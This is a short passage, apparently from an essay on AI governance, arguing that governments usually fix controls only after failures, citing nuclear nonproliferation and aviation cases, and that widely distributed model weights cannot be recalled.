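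Governments also tended to fix their controls only after a failure. The IAEA got its Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, Resolution 1540 followed the exposure of Khan, and Congress rewrote aviation law after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Acting late is tolerable when officials can still seize the next shipment or ground the remaining aircraft, but they could not recall a model whose weights were already on thousands of computers.
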